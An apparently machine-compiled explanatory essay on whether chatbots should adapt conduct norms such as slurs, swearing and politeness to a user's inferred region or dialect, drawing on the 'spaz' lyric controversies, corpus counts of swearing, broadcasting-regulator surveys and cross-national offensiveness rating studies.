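# Should conversational AI adjust its conduct norms to the user's inferred dialect or region?

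## What it would mean for a chatbot to follow local norms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT talk with people in most countries, and those people disagree about which words are offensive, how much a request should be softened, whether a stranger may use a first name, and when an insult between friends counts as affection. Rules of this kind are conduct norms, which govern how people say things, not whether what they say is true. Developers have to decide whether a chatbot follows the same conduct norms with everybody or varies them with the user. To vary them, the chatbot needs some evidence about who the user is, such as their region or their dialect, meaning a variety of a language that belongs to a region or community and has its own words, grammar and sounds. Users often mention neither, so the chatbot would have to infer them.

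Following local norms is an old idea in software design. *Match relevant social norms*, a Microsoft guideline for people who design AI products, advises delivering a service the way users would expect, given their social and cultural context. Its example is an informal tone, which may seem friendly in the United States but impolite in more formal cultures. This advice is easy to agree with but harder to apply to particular words and users.

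### The word "spaz"

Suppose a user types, "Write a joking text to my friend Sam, who knocked over a whole tray of drinks last night, and call him a spaz." The user gives no location and says nothing else about Sam. Many Americans consider "spaz" a mild word for someone clumsy or overexcited, while many Britons consider it a slur against disabled people.

"Spaz" comes from "spastic", once an ordinary medical term for people with cerebral palsy. The linguist Ben Zimmer wrote in Language Log's *"Spastic" and a different kind of "word crime"* (2014) that "spaz" had lost its medical association in the United States by the 1980s and become playground slang, while in Britain the association grew stronger. The BBC attributed this to publicity around Joey Deacon, a man with cerebral palsy who appeared on the children's programme *Blue Peter* in 1981. Zimmer was responding to the American comedian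 "Weird Al" Yankovic, who had just rhymed "spastic" with "sarcastic" in a song and then apologized, saying he hadn't known that some people considered it a slur. The golfer Tiger Woods had made a similar apology in 2006.

It happened twice more in the summer of 2022. In June the American singer Lizzo released "Grrrls", which used the word "spaz". Within days she had rerecorded the line and published a statement about the harm words can do, according to NPR's *As Lizzo was called out for ableism* (2022). Weeks later Beyoncé used the word in "Heated", on her album *Renaissance*. Her publicist told NPR that the word, "not used intentionally in a harmful way", would be removed (*Beyoncé will change a lyric in her latest album*, 2022). The campaigner who had pressed both singers, Hannah Diviney, is Australian, and she told the Australian broadcaster SBS that other pupils had mocked her with the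 word at school. So the difference in how people hear the word is not simply one between America and Britain.

The four apologies show that native speakers of English used the word in public, apparently without expecting trouble, and that listeners elsewhere heard a slur. They don't measure how many people in any country mind the word. In Britain, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom has surveyed attitudes to the parent word, "spastic". *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) puts it in the strongest of three classes, among words that need a clear justification before anyone broadcasts them. The survey did not test "spaz" itself.

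### Manner, facts and serious harm

Sam's text raises a question of manner, unlike two related requests. If the user asks whether "spaz" is offensive in Britain, the correct answer is the same in Ohio as in Leeds, and a chatbot that told Americans the word was harmless everywhere would be wrong. If the user asks for fifty messages to torment a classmate who has cerebral palsy, that is a request for help with harassment, and no local custom about teasing makes it acceptable.

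OpenAI draws a similar line. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), its statement about adapting ChatGPT to particular countries, allows localization (giving users in different places different default behaviour) to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. OpenAI's bans on enabling severe harms, such as terrorism and mass surveillance, apply in every country. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel's *Appropriateness is all you need!* (2023) makes a related philosophical distinction between utterances that are socially inappropriate, which depends on the setting, and those that are morally inappropriate, which does not.

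Rules against slurs are hard to classify as moral or social. People who think "spaz" wrongs disabled people no matter who says or hears it will call the rule against it moral and exempt no region. Others think the wrong depends on what the speaker and listener take the word to mean, and they will call the rule social. In *Artists have changed song lyrics before*, Radhika Marya interviewed Nsenga Burton, a cultural critic at Emory University, for CNN, and Burton's view was in between. She said that the two singers had used the word in a sense unrelated to disability, but that speakers should change a word when listeners don't take it as they meant it.

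Treating Sam's text as a matter of conduct makes sense, since nothing in the request suggests that the user is attacking Sam for a disability. But slurs and swearing probably still need separate treatment. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), which drew on 4,289 British adults and discussion groups, found that participants consistently distinguished between the two. Swearing bothered them less because it did not single out a group, and they regarded language about mental and physical health as particularly sensitive. A chatbot could reasonably relax its norms on "bloody" in one country without doing the same for "spaz".

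### Whose norms are local?

Conduct norms can attach to a person's language, dialect, region, nationality or community, and these often suggest different norms for the same person. For example, a woman with cerebral palsy might have grown up in Atlanta, speak African American English (AAE, the dialect of many Black Americans) and now work in Leeds. Knowing that she speaks English isn't enough to tell whether "spaz" would offend her. In AAE, by Burton's account, the word can mean being "in the zone" or going all out. In the north of England, many of her colleagues would wince at it. She is also American, and she belongs to the community that the slur targets. A system that guessed her norms from any one of these facts could easily be wrong.

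Black disabled people were part of the 2022 argument over "spaz". Vilissa Thompson, a Black disabled activist, complained to NPR that white disabled people had dominated the discussion in both countries, while Black people in both were pointing out that they used the word differently. In Okayplayer's *Why Beyoncé And Lizzo Saying "Spaz" Is Complicated*, a Black disabled writer admitted not having known that the word was a slur, but insisted that people do use it as one against Black disabled people. The writer argued that talk about dialect should not become a reason to dismiss them.

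British views of other words are just as mixed. Ofcom's researchers asked discussion groups of British residents of South Asian background about "kaala", a word for a dark-skinned person. Pakistani participants mostly called it mild, Indian participants moderate and Bangladeshi participants strongly offensive. Scottish participants rated "Hun", a sectarian insult, as strong, although its overall rating was moderate. These groups were small, so they can show that a difference exists but not reliably how large it is. Age complicates matters further. Among the readers who replied to Zimmer on Language Log, one who grew up in Texas in the 1950s and 60s remembered "spaz" having the meaning it now has in Britain, and one from suburban North London in the 1980s remembered it as innocuous.

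### What a system has to go on

A chatbot never observes a norm directly. It has signals, each of which bears on a different part of the picture:

- Stated settings. The user may have picked a country or a language, or written a standing instruction such as "I'm in Glasgow, swear all you like". An instruction like that speaks to conduct. Choosing "English (UK)" from a menu may express nothing beyond a preference about spelling.
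- Network address. The number attached to an internet connection lets a service estimate which country, and sometimes which city, the connection comes from. It gives a location, so it puts the woman from Atlanta in Leeds, and it can put a traveller almost anywhere.
- Spelling and vocabulary. "Colour", "mum" and "y'all" are evidence of dialect or schooling.
- Accent, when the user speaks aloud. This often reflects where someone grew up more than where they live.
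- Conversation history. Earlier messages, and earlier conversations if the product stores them, show how this person actually talks, whatever group they belong to.

How accurately a system can read these signals is an empirical question, but even if it read them all perfectly, it would know only about the user, and Sam is the one who will open the message. An American writing to a friend in Manchester needs the British norm more than the American one. Lizzo and Beyoncé were in the same position, because they wrote their lyrics under one set of norms and their listeners held several. Ofcom found in its 2026 research that audiences consider who is speaking, how and why, as well as the word itself. A guess about the user's dialect supplies only a little of that information.

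### Four policies

Developers have four broad ways to handle this, which they can combine.

Developers can set one global default, which is what the chatbot does when nobody has asked for anything else. Users in Ohio and Leeds would then get the same treatment of "spaz". The chatbot might write Sam's text without comment, or replace the word with "klutz" and explain why in a sentence. Or it might write the text as the user wanted and add that many British and Australian readers take the word as a disability slur. A global default still isn't neutral, because each of these treatments suits some places better than others.

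A chatbot that localizes its norms has to guess the user's region or dialect before it replies. If it infers that the user is American, it writes the text without comment; if it infers that the user is British, it warns the user or swaps the word. A wrong guess can lead a British user to send a slur without a warning, or give an American an unwanted lesson about a word that seemed harmless. The choice between region and dialect also matters, since the woman from Atlanta gets the British treatment under one and quite possibly the permissive treatment under the other.

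Some localization doesn't require guessing about the individual user. OpenAI has piloted a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, so the country is known from the start. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported plans for a version suited to the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates. A national edition avoids some wrong guesses, but it still treats everyone in the country as having the same norms.

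Under mirroring, the chatbot matches the tone and wording the user has shown in the conversation and makes no guess about their group. The user wrote "spaz" and sounded affectionate, so the chatbot writes it too. If the user had asked in careful, formal sentences for a gentle joke about the spilled drinks, a mirroring chatbot would have no reason to introduce the word, even if every other signal pointed to Ohio. A first message gives the chatbot little to mirror, and mirroring doesn't protect Sam, because the chatbot reuses whatever language the user brings.

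Finally, the chatbot could tell the user that many people in Britain consider the word a slur, and ask whether Sam would take it as a joke. This leaves the decision to the user, who knows Sam, but it adds a turn to the conversation, and doing it for every doubtful word would be exhausting. A setting for region or strong language would spare the user the repeated questions. But many people never open a settings page, so the setting needs a default, and choosing it means choosing one of the other three policies.

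### How conduct gets into a model

A language model's conduct comes from several stages of training and use rather than from a programmed list of manners. A local norm could enter at any of those stages.

The earliest source of a chatbot's norms is its training text. A model learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of writing, and in doing so it picks up usage, including rude usage. If most of the sentences containing "spaz" come from Americans, the American sense will tend to dominate. Browning and LeCun observed in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could say the wrong thing only by producing a statistically unlikely continuation.

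In the next stage of training, people compare or score the model's replies, and further training makes the replies they favour more likely. Browning and LeCun thought this step moved ChatGPT from plausible text towards text that a person would judge appropriate. Kempt and colleagues looked at LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, whose raters scored replies for qualities such as being sensible, specific and interesting, and applied a separate list of safety criteria. They pointed out that a chatbot could score well on those qualities while using slurs and mean-spirited language, so all the norms had to come from the safety list. They concluded that this kind of training leaves social norms implicit or omits them. Raters who all grew up with the American sense of "spaz" could approve Sam's text without any document recording that anyone had made a choice.

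Written rules make such choices visible. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, included guidelines that context alone could override, whether that context came from cues in the conversation, background knowledge or the user's history. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone may change in response to implicit cues like these, but truthfulness gives way only to an explicit instruction. "Background knowledge" is broad enough to include a guess about someone's region, although the pirate example rests on a request. According to the release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an October 2026 revision removed most of the detailed style guidance and added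 material on memory and personalization. OpenAI trains its models towards the *Model Spec* but acknowledges that their behaviour does not fully match it.

Training text, ratings and rules shape a single model that serves everyone, but the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, can differ from one user to the next. Saved preferences and memories often reach the model in a similar way. Adding a line that says the user is in the United Kingdom is about the easiest way to bring in a local norm, because it requires no retraining. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI named system messages as one way it might adapt a model's behaviour, and promised to be open about significant changes.

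A model may also localize without any such line, even if nobody decided that it should. British and American writers use "spaz" in different contexts, and a model trained on both can learn to associate each sense with the spelling and vocabulary that tend to accompany it. A request for a joke about Sam that mentions his "mum" might then get a more guarded reply than the same request with "mom", even though the developer would describe its policy as a single global default.

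## Corpora and word surveys: how swearing and politeness differ by place and community

A chatbot has little reason to follow local norms unless they differ on more than a few well-known words like "spaz". Linguists check this mainly by counting words in a corpus (a large collection of text) or by asking people which words they mind. The two methods often give different results, and a developer who relied on counts alone would get some norms backwards.

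### Who swears most online

Martin Schweinberger and Kate Burridge, linguists at Australian universities, searched more than 1.7 billion words of web text from 20 English-speaking regions for a 2025 paper in the journal *Lingua*. They found 597 forms of vulgar words, 201 of them forms of "fuck". The total includes inventive spellings such as "4rseholes" and abbreviations such as "wtf". They summarized the work for general readers in Monash Lens' *201 ways to say 'f\*ck'*.

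Americans swore most, with vulgar words making up 0.036% of the American text (about one word in 2,800), compared with 0.025% of the British text and 0.022% of the Australian. Singapore came fourth, and Monash University's *Who swears the most online* lists New Zealand, Malaysia, Ireland, Jamaica and Canada after it. Despite their reputation for swearing, Australians also ranked behind Americans and Britons when the researchers counted people instead of words. About 9.4% of Australian users swore at least once, compared with about 10% of British users and 12% to 13.3% of Americans.

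Social media data don't support the stereotype either. Schweinberger and Burridge cite separate research on X, covering more than 435,000 users and 7.8 billion words. Americans used "fuck" most, followed by Britons and then Australians, though Australians spelled it most creatively.

Favourite words also differ by country. Americans strongly preferred variations on "ass" and "asshole", the Irish "feck", the British the c-word, and Pakistanis "butt" and "butthole". The researchers found only one statistically significant aversion, the American avoidance of "bloody". Americans may avoid the word because it sounds foreign to them rather than because they find it rude.

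People in countries where English is the dominant language generally swore more, and with more variety, than people in places such as India, Ghana and the Philippines. Schweinberger and Burridge suggest that this is partly because language classes rarely teach swearing. If they are right, a low rate in Ghana may reflect how people there learned English more than how they would react to a chatbot that swore. (They explain Singapore's high rank by the growing number of Singaporeans who treat English as a native language, and by young people swearing to push back against authority.)

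### What web pages leave out

The text behind this ranking is old, because Schweinberger and Burridge used the Corpus of Global Web-based English (GloWbE), which its makers compiled from 1.8 million web pages in late 2012. They sorted pages by the country of the website, which isn't always the country of the writer. The linguist Lynne Murphy, who used the same corpus in *Separated by a common im/politeness marker* (2025), estimated from a small test of spellings such as "color" that 10% to 15% of the writers on its British and American pages come from somewhere else. Country is also the only social fact that the corpus records directly, so researchers can't use it to compare Glasgow with London, or AAE with other American English.

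The corpus also lacks private messages, and Schweinberger and Burridge's data exclude social media. People swear a good deal in both. *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier estimates that taboo words make up 0.5% of the words adults speak, about 80 a day, and 1% of the words they write on Twitter. Those rates are about 14 and 28 times the American rate in the web text. The ratios are rough because the researchers didn't all count the same words, but differences in definition can't easily explain such a large gap. Most swearing probably happens in conversation, and a chat with a chatbot is more like a conversation than like a company's website.

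Even in a perfect corpus of conversations, a word count would also leave out how the listener reacted. "You bloody idiot" looks the same on the page whether an old friend or an angry stranger said it. To find out whether it hurt, a researcher would need the reply or some knowledge of the relationship.

### Frequency and offence

Tourism Australia ran a worldwide advertising campaign with the slogan "So where the bloody hell are you". The University of Queensland's *Global study finds Australians are third most prolific swearers* (2025) reports that Canada banned the advertisement, Britain banned it from television and billboards, and Singapore censored it. Yet Britons swear more online than Australians do, and Singaporeans swear almost as much as Australians. In Australia, a government-funded road safety campaign has told people since the 1980s that anyone who drinks and drives is "a bloody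 idiot".

A few official decisions show that a mild swear word on a billboard can draw objections even in a country where people swear heavily online, though such decisions don't measure public opinion. Schweinberger and Burridge describe something similar in the United States, where people often frown on swearing in public. They suggest, without testing it, that Americans swear freely online because they value personal expression and feel anonymous there.

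Sulpizio and colleagues measured the relation between use and offence more directly. They asked people in 17 countries to list taboo words and compared how many people listed each word with how often it appears in written text. Written frequency is a good guide to how familiar people are with ordinary words, but for taboo words the average correlation was 0.03, close to zero. Words that people found more offensive appeared less often in writing.

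A word can be rare in a corpus because it is foreign to the writers' dialect or because they avoid it. Americans seldom write "bloody" because it isn't part of their usual vocabulary, and they seldom publish the worst racial slurs because nearly everyone knows those words are unacceptable. Common words are also hard to interpret, because people may use them constantly among friends and never in front of a customer. Language models learn from this kind of text. Sulpizio and colleagues note that such models usually need many examples of a word to learn about it, but writers supply the fewest examples of the most offensive words.

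### Which words people call taboo

For Sulpizio and colleagues' research, 18 laboratories recruited 1,046 native speakers of 13 languages and asked them to list every taboo word they could think of, without censoring themselves. The laboratories then recruited a second group, aged 18 to 40, to rate the most commonly listed words, mixed with ordinary ones. To rate offensiveness, for example, participants saw six words at a time and picked the most and the least offensive. The researchers turned thousands of such choices into a score between 0 and 1 for each word.

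They collected separate ratings of offensiveness (how inappropriate the rater personally finds a word) and tabooness (how unacceptable the rater thinks it is in most social situations). The two ratings have an average correlation of 0.71, but people clearly distinguish between what bothers them and what they think is socially unacceptable. For example, "sex" and "vagina" offend few English speakers, but people still avoid these words in some company.

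The countries had much in common. Some version of the c-word was among the ten most frequently listed words in every sample. Sexual words and slurs filled most of the lists of worst words, and the sexual words were overwhelmingly about women's bodies or somebody's mother. Insults about disability, including "spastic", ranked among the worst words in most languages. The researchers also built a statistical model to predict whether a word was taboo from features such as how unpleasant and how exciting people found it. They tested the model on each sample after fitting it to all the others. It was right for 75% of words in Setswana, the lowest score, and for 93% in British English.

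People in different countries seem to share a sense of what makes a word taboo, but the words vary. Sexual terms dominated the worst words in the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking samples, while slurs were more prominent in English-speaking countries and central Europe. The slurs reflected local history, with Americans listing slurs for Mexicans and Britons listing slurs for Pakistanis. Blasphemy reached the top 20 only in Italy.

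For a chatbot deciding between American and British norms, comparisons between countries that share a language are more useful. Sulpizio and colleagues had English ratings from Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States. Between any two of these countries, ratings correlated substantially, above 0.70 for offensiveness and above 0.65 for tabooness. Some of the remaining difference is noise, since ratings from two random halves of one country's raters typically correlated at about 0.87 for offensiveness. But these figures cover only words that appeared on both countries' lists, so they would tend to miss words that are taboo in one country and barely noticed in another, which are the words most likely to cause problems for a chatbot.

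Ratings of individual words varied considerably between countries. "Dick" was about equally taboo in all five, but how offensive it was differed. The n-word was extremely offensive everywhere, yet less taboo in Britain than elsewhere. "Retard" was more offensive but less taboo in the United States than in Canada or Australia, so Americans seem to mind the word more while believing that their society tolerates it. In Spanish, "maricón", a slur for gay men, was equally taboo in Spain and Chile but more offensive in Spain, and "puto" was more offensive in Chile. Developers who wanted a chatbot to follow the American norm on "retard" would first have to decide whether that meant how offensive Americans find the word or how much they think others will tolerate it.

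These scores are relative to the other words on each list, so they can't show that people in one country are more easily offended than people in another. The raters had volunteered to look at obscenities, and the researchers warn that the general public may find the words more offensive than the raters did.

### How attitudes move

Broadcasting regulators survey larger and more representative samples, and they repeat their surveys every few years. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority surveyed 1,501 adults online in September 2025 for *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025) and weighted the answers to match the census. Respondents judged 31 words in 12 settings, such as a late-night comedy set or a sports commentary. The n-word ranked highest, with 70% considering it totally unacceptable in every setting. "Spastic" was in the middle of the list at 49%, "fuck" was well below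 it at 38%, and "mental" was last at 20%.

Some words have changed places since 2013. The following figures are the percentages of New Zealanders who called a word totally or fairly unacceptable when an interviewee said it on air:

| Word | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 77 | 79 | 81 | 85 |
| "Retard" | 57 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| "Bitch" | 40 | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| "Fuck" | 68 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
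| "Jesus Fucking Christ" | 79 | 73 | 67 | 70 |

In 2013 New Zealanders objected to "fuck" more than to "retard", by 11 percentage points, but by 2025 they objected to "retard" more, by 10 points. A chatbot whose conduct norms were based on older New Zealand writing could easily still treat "fuck" as the more offensive word.

British attitudes have moved in a similar direction. The Royal Television Society's *Ofcom report reveals changing attitude to racist language* describes a survey that found people less tolerant of discriminatory language than in 2010, and generally more tolerant of swearing. In Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021), audiences were relaxed about most swearing, particularly when it was accidental and quickly followed by an apology. For its latest edition, Ofcom asked people in March 2026 about 183 words and phrases, with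 at least 1,000 people judging each. They gave separate ratings for use before and after the 9 p.m. watershed, when British broadcasters can generally begin showing material unsuitable for children. Ofcom reports that participants believed society was still becoming more relaxed about swearing and less tolerant of discrimination, though this is their impression rather than a measured trend.

The trend may not continue. In 2021, the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Audiences less tolerant of racial or cultural slurs, more relaxed over F-word* described softening attitudes to blasphemy and "fuck". By 2025, New Zealanders had become stricter about 15 of the 26 words that appeared in both surveys. The share who considered the c-word totally unacceptable fell from 72% in 2013 to 57% in 2021, then rose to 66% in 2025. The Authority thinks heated debate about the word, including in parliament,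 may have caused the rise.

New Zealanders also disagree with each other, often widely. "Fuck" was totally or fairly unacceptable to 72% of Christians but 45% of people with no religion, and to 72% of women over 60 but 42% of men aged 40 to 59. Religion made little difference to opinions on racial slurs, but ethnicity sometimes did. "Coconut", an insult for Pacific people, was unacceptable to 75% of both Māori and Pacific respondents and to 49% of Asian New Zealanders. The Pacific group had fewer than 170 people, so its figures could be off by eight or nine points. A chatbot that correctly identified a user as a New Zealander still could not reliably predict whether that user minded "fuck".

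Setting mattered about as much as who was listening. In stand-up comedy after 8.30 p.m., 44% of respondents found "fuck" unacceptable, compared with 74% when the host of a breakfast radio show said it. The range for the n-word was much narrower, from 78% to 89%. None of the 12 settings resembles a private exchange with a chatbot, where the only audience is an adult who may have sworn first. The surveys are therefore better evidence for ranking words by offensiveness than for deciding what a chatbot may say. They also don't show whether Britons are stricter than New Zealanders, because the two regulators ask different questions about different lists of words.

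### "Please" in British and American requests

Many users make requests more often than they swear. Murphy and De Felice (2019), in *Routine politeness in American and British English requests*, compared 675 requests from each of two collections of workplace email, one from a British company and the other from an American one (Murphy's blog post *please find attached*, 2015). They gathered every request, however it was phrased, and then checked which ones included "please".

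The British requests contained "please" about twice as often as the American ones. Other researchers have found the same ratio in recorded speech and in experiments where people write down what they would say in a given situation. But the two countries use the word differently, so the ratio doesn't show that the British are twice as polite. In the British emails, "please" typically appeared in set phrases that asked almost nothing of the reader, such as "Please see attached". Murphy and De Felice conclude that "please" is a matter of convention in British English, while in American English it tends to mark an unequal relationship.

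American research that Murphy reviews fits this explanation. In one experiment, adding "please" to a small request to a stranger was counterproductive, apparently because it sounded too formal or like pleading. In a companion experiment with more at stake, "please" worked much better. An American might therefore read a British colleague's routine "please" as stiff or slightly desperate, and a British reader might find an American's friendly request abrupt.

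A simple word count shows none of this. In GloWbE, Murphy found about 241 uses of "please" per million words on British sites and 238 on American ones. A search for the word picks up "Oh please. No one believes that" along with real requests, and Murphy thinks web pages being public may also have narrowed the gap. The difference appears when researchers start with requests and look at how people make them.

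Two companies provide limited evidence for a difference between two countries, since offices have their own habits, but the speech research supports the same conclusion. Local stereotypes are again a poor guide. Murphy cites work that found similar rates of "please" in the north and south of England, despite the common belief that their manners differ. If a chatbot drafts an email to someone in Leeds, adding "please" to requests is a reasonable default. A mistake here would make the email sound a little off, which is much less serious than sending Sam a slur.

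### Words inside a community

The meaning of some words depends on whether the speaker belongs to a particular group. Reclaimed words, such as "queer", are slurs that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. According to the Jersey Evening Post, participants in Ofcom's 2021 discussion groups noted that "queer" is part of the acronym LGBTQ+ and can describe a person's identity without offence.

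National surveys are a poor guide to words that one community uses differently from others. In 2025 New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority added to its survey the form of the n-word that ends in "a", which is common in hip hop and in some Black Americans' everyday speech. It ranked second, with 67% calling it totally unacceptable. In a song on the radio, 77% considered it totally or fairly unacceptable. The survey described the programme and the speaker's job but not the speaker's race, and few respondents were African American. Their answers are good evidence of how the word would be received on New Zealand radio, but not of how two friends in Atlanta hear it.

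In a 1998 essay on African American English and "so-called obscenity", the linguist Arthur Spears described an uncensored way of speaking in which words that outsiders consider obscene or insulting, such as the n-word and "motherfucker", can be neutral. Whether they are insults depends on the speakers and the situation. "Ass" is an especially clear case because it often has a grammatical function. "His ass" can mean "him", and "-ass" can strengthen an adjective. Spears argued that nobody can judge whether such speech is obscene without knowing the norms of the people who use it.

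The finding that Americans favour variations on "ass" in web text is open to some doubt, because a count of the word combines insults, intensifiers and something close to a pronoun. The web corpus GloWbE has no label for African American English (AAE) that would help separate these uses. A related error is that toxicity classifiers, programs that score text for offensiveness, have labelled harmless AAE as abusive.

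Spears's essay rests on close description and argument, so it can't show how many AAE speakers accept these words. Many Black Americans object to anyone using the n-word. But if Spears is broadly right, an AAE speaker who uses one of these words may well mean no harm, and a chatbot shouldn't respond with a warning about language. That doesn't mean the chatbot should use the word too. Andrea Calude, a linguist at the University of Waikato who was not involved in the swearing study, observed in The Express Tribune that people who break local patterns of speech identify themselves as outsiders. A chatbot is an outsider to every such community, however accurately it guesses the user's dialect, and permission to use an in-group word usually depends on belonging to the group.

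## Rating studies: how much of the disagreement about offence is regional

The word surveys mostly compare national averages. A chatbot talks with one person at a time, so its developers also need to know how much people from the same country disagree. Rating studies can measure disagreement both between and within countries. Researchers ask people in several countries to rate how offensive the same sentences are, then calculate how much of the variation in ratings is explained by country. AI developers train and test their models on ratings like these.

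### Differences between regions

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"), and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The 4,554 comments came from datasets published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The researchers chose half of them from comments likely to divide raters. Another 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the rest expressed moral sentiments.

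People in the Arab countries gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.19, followed by Latin Americans at 1.13. The lowest averages, both 0.80, came from Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight regions, 25 differed by more than chance would easily explain. North America and Western Europe were one of the three exceptions.

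The regional differences remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender and social status. They also remained, though somewhat smaller, among the half of the raters given a written definition of extreme offensiveness. So different understandings of the word "offensive" don't fully explain the regional differences.

But a study with this many ratings can detect very small differences. The strictest and most lenient regions were 0.39 points apart on a scale four points long. Ratings within each of those regions varied far more, with standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 1.2 to 1.5 points. Some of that variation arises because some comments are nastier than others, and the rest comes from the people rating them.

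### How much a person's country reveals

Davani and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the spread in the ratings into variance shares, meaning the part of all the spread that each factor accounts for:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual differences between raters | 39.5% |
| Country | 2.9% |
| Region | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 56.9% |

"Everything else" includes differences between the comments, raters' reactions to particular comments, and chance. The first three rows describe how strict a rater is in general, compared with other raters. Together they make up 43.1% of the spread. Country and region contribute 3.6 of those 43.1 points, or about 8% of the differences between raters in general strictness.

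Even 8% overstates how much a chatbot would gain from knowing a user's country. If a developer has to guess how strict a new user is without any information, the best guess is the worldwide average, and the typical error is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Learning the user's country removes 8% of the variance. The square root of the remaining 0.92 is about 0.96, so the typical error shrinks by only about 4%.

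Suppose one country is one standard deviation stricter than the average country and another is one standard deviation more lenient. If strictness follows a bell curve, a person picked at random from the stricter country will be stricter than one picked from the lenient country about two times in three, compared with the one in two expected by chance. A chatbot that relaxed its manners for everyone in the lenient country would therefore misjudge a great many people there, even if it always knew where they lived.

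Region is an even worse guide than country. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6. Grouping countries into regions hides some of this variation, since India and China are both in Asia. A product with one set of conduct norms for "Asia" and another for "Europe" would discard most of the little information that a user's location provides.

In *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same social media comments from workers in 50 countries. Differences between countries were highly significant, but ratings varied more between individuals than between countries.

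In *D3CODE* (2024), Davani and colleagues published the ratings from their 4,309 participants as a dataset and analysed how well the raters agreed. Because the participants are the same, this is a further analysis of the result rather than a second study. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people from the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and people from different regions scored between 0.09 and 0.11. Western Europeans agreed with each other slightly more than with outsiders, but no region came close to a shared standard.

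### Who the raters were

These figures describe people who read English comfortably and take paid surveys online. Davani and colleagues recruited only people who reported a high level of English, and they acknowledge that the samples may not represent the regions well. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people may know American manners better than their neighbours do, which would make countries look more alike than they are. Testing in English could also create differences between countries if some participants miss the connotations of an insult.

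Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood English comments less well. Raters elsewhere may have been more willing to guess, and any guesses stayed in the data because the researchers removed only the comments that people admitted not understanding.

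Raters in China gave much lower ratings than those in any other country. About two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, also a larger share than in any other country. Davani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low ratings reflected Chinese norms or the particular people they had recruited. They repeated the regional analysis without China and still found significant differences. South Korea and Qatar had only 43 and 57 raters, so their national averages are also uncertain.

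The comments are also old, since Jigsaw released the two datasets in 2018 and 2019, and many of them concern American arguments about religion and gender. Country might well explain a larger share of the disagreement over newer comments on more local subjects, but that share would have to be several times larger before country became a good guide to what an individual finds offensive.

Some of the 39.5% share for individuals probably reflects how people use rating scales rather than how offended they are. Someone who rarely picks the top of any scale will look lenient whatever they feel. But people in different countries can also use scales differently, so it isn't obvious that correcting for this would make place more important.

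### Care and Purity

Davani and colleagues also looked for reasons behind the differences. After rating the comments, people answered 36 questions from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores how much a person values Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Care means avoiding emotional and physical harm to others, and Purity means avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation.

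Only the scores for Care and Purity helped to explain the regional differences. These scores varied by region, and people with higher scores generally found the comments more offensive. The trend was reversed in the Sinosphere, which the researchers attribute to the Chinese sample.

The researchers then split each person's score into their country's average and their distance from it. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points higher, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. Neither country average had a statistically significant effect, and the researchers concluded that individuals' moral values matter much more than where they live.

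That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was 0.27, nearly twice the individual effect of 0.14. It was not statistically significant, partly because the study compared only 21 countries but thousands of individuals, so a sizeable national effect remains possible. The individual effect is also modest, at about a third of the gap between the strictest and most lenient regions. The ratings show that individuals differ greatly, but Care and Purity explain only part of that variation.

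A further result from *D3CODE* supports this reading. Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six groups with similar moral values and measured how much the members of each group agreed about the comments. Agreement was 0.18 in one group, higher than in any region, but 0.07 in another, lower than in any region. Even a chatbot that knew a user's moral values would therefore often have to guess what that user finds offensive.

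### What a majority vote hides

Many datasets use the majority vote of a few raters to represent what "Americans" or "Britons" think of a post, which can hide disagreement within each country.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Five people from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) judged whether each post was hate speech, and the majority in each country decided that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

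Nationality added only about two percentage points to the disagreement between groups of raters. Groups from different countries disagreed on about 21% of posts, but any two groups of five people will disagree sometimes, wherever they come from. To measure how often, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality, drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgements of each post, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups disagreed about 19% of the time.

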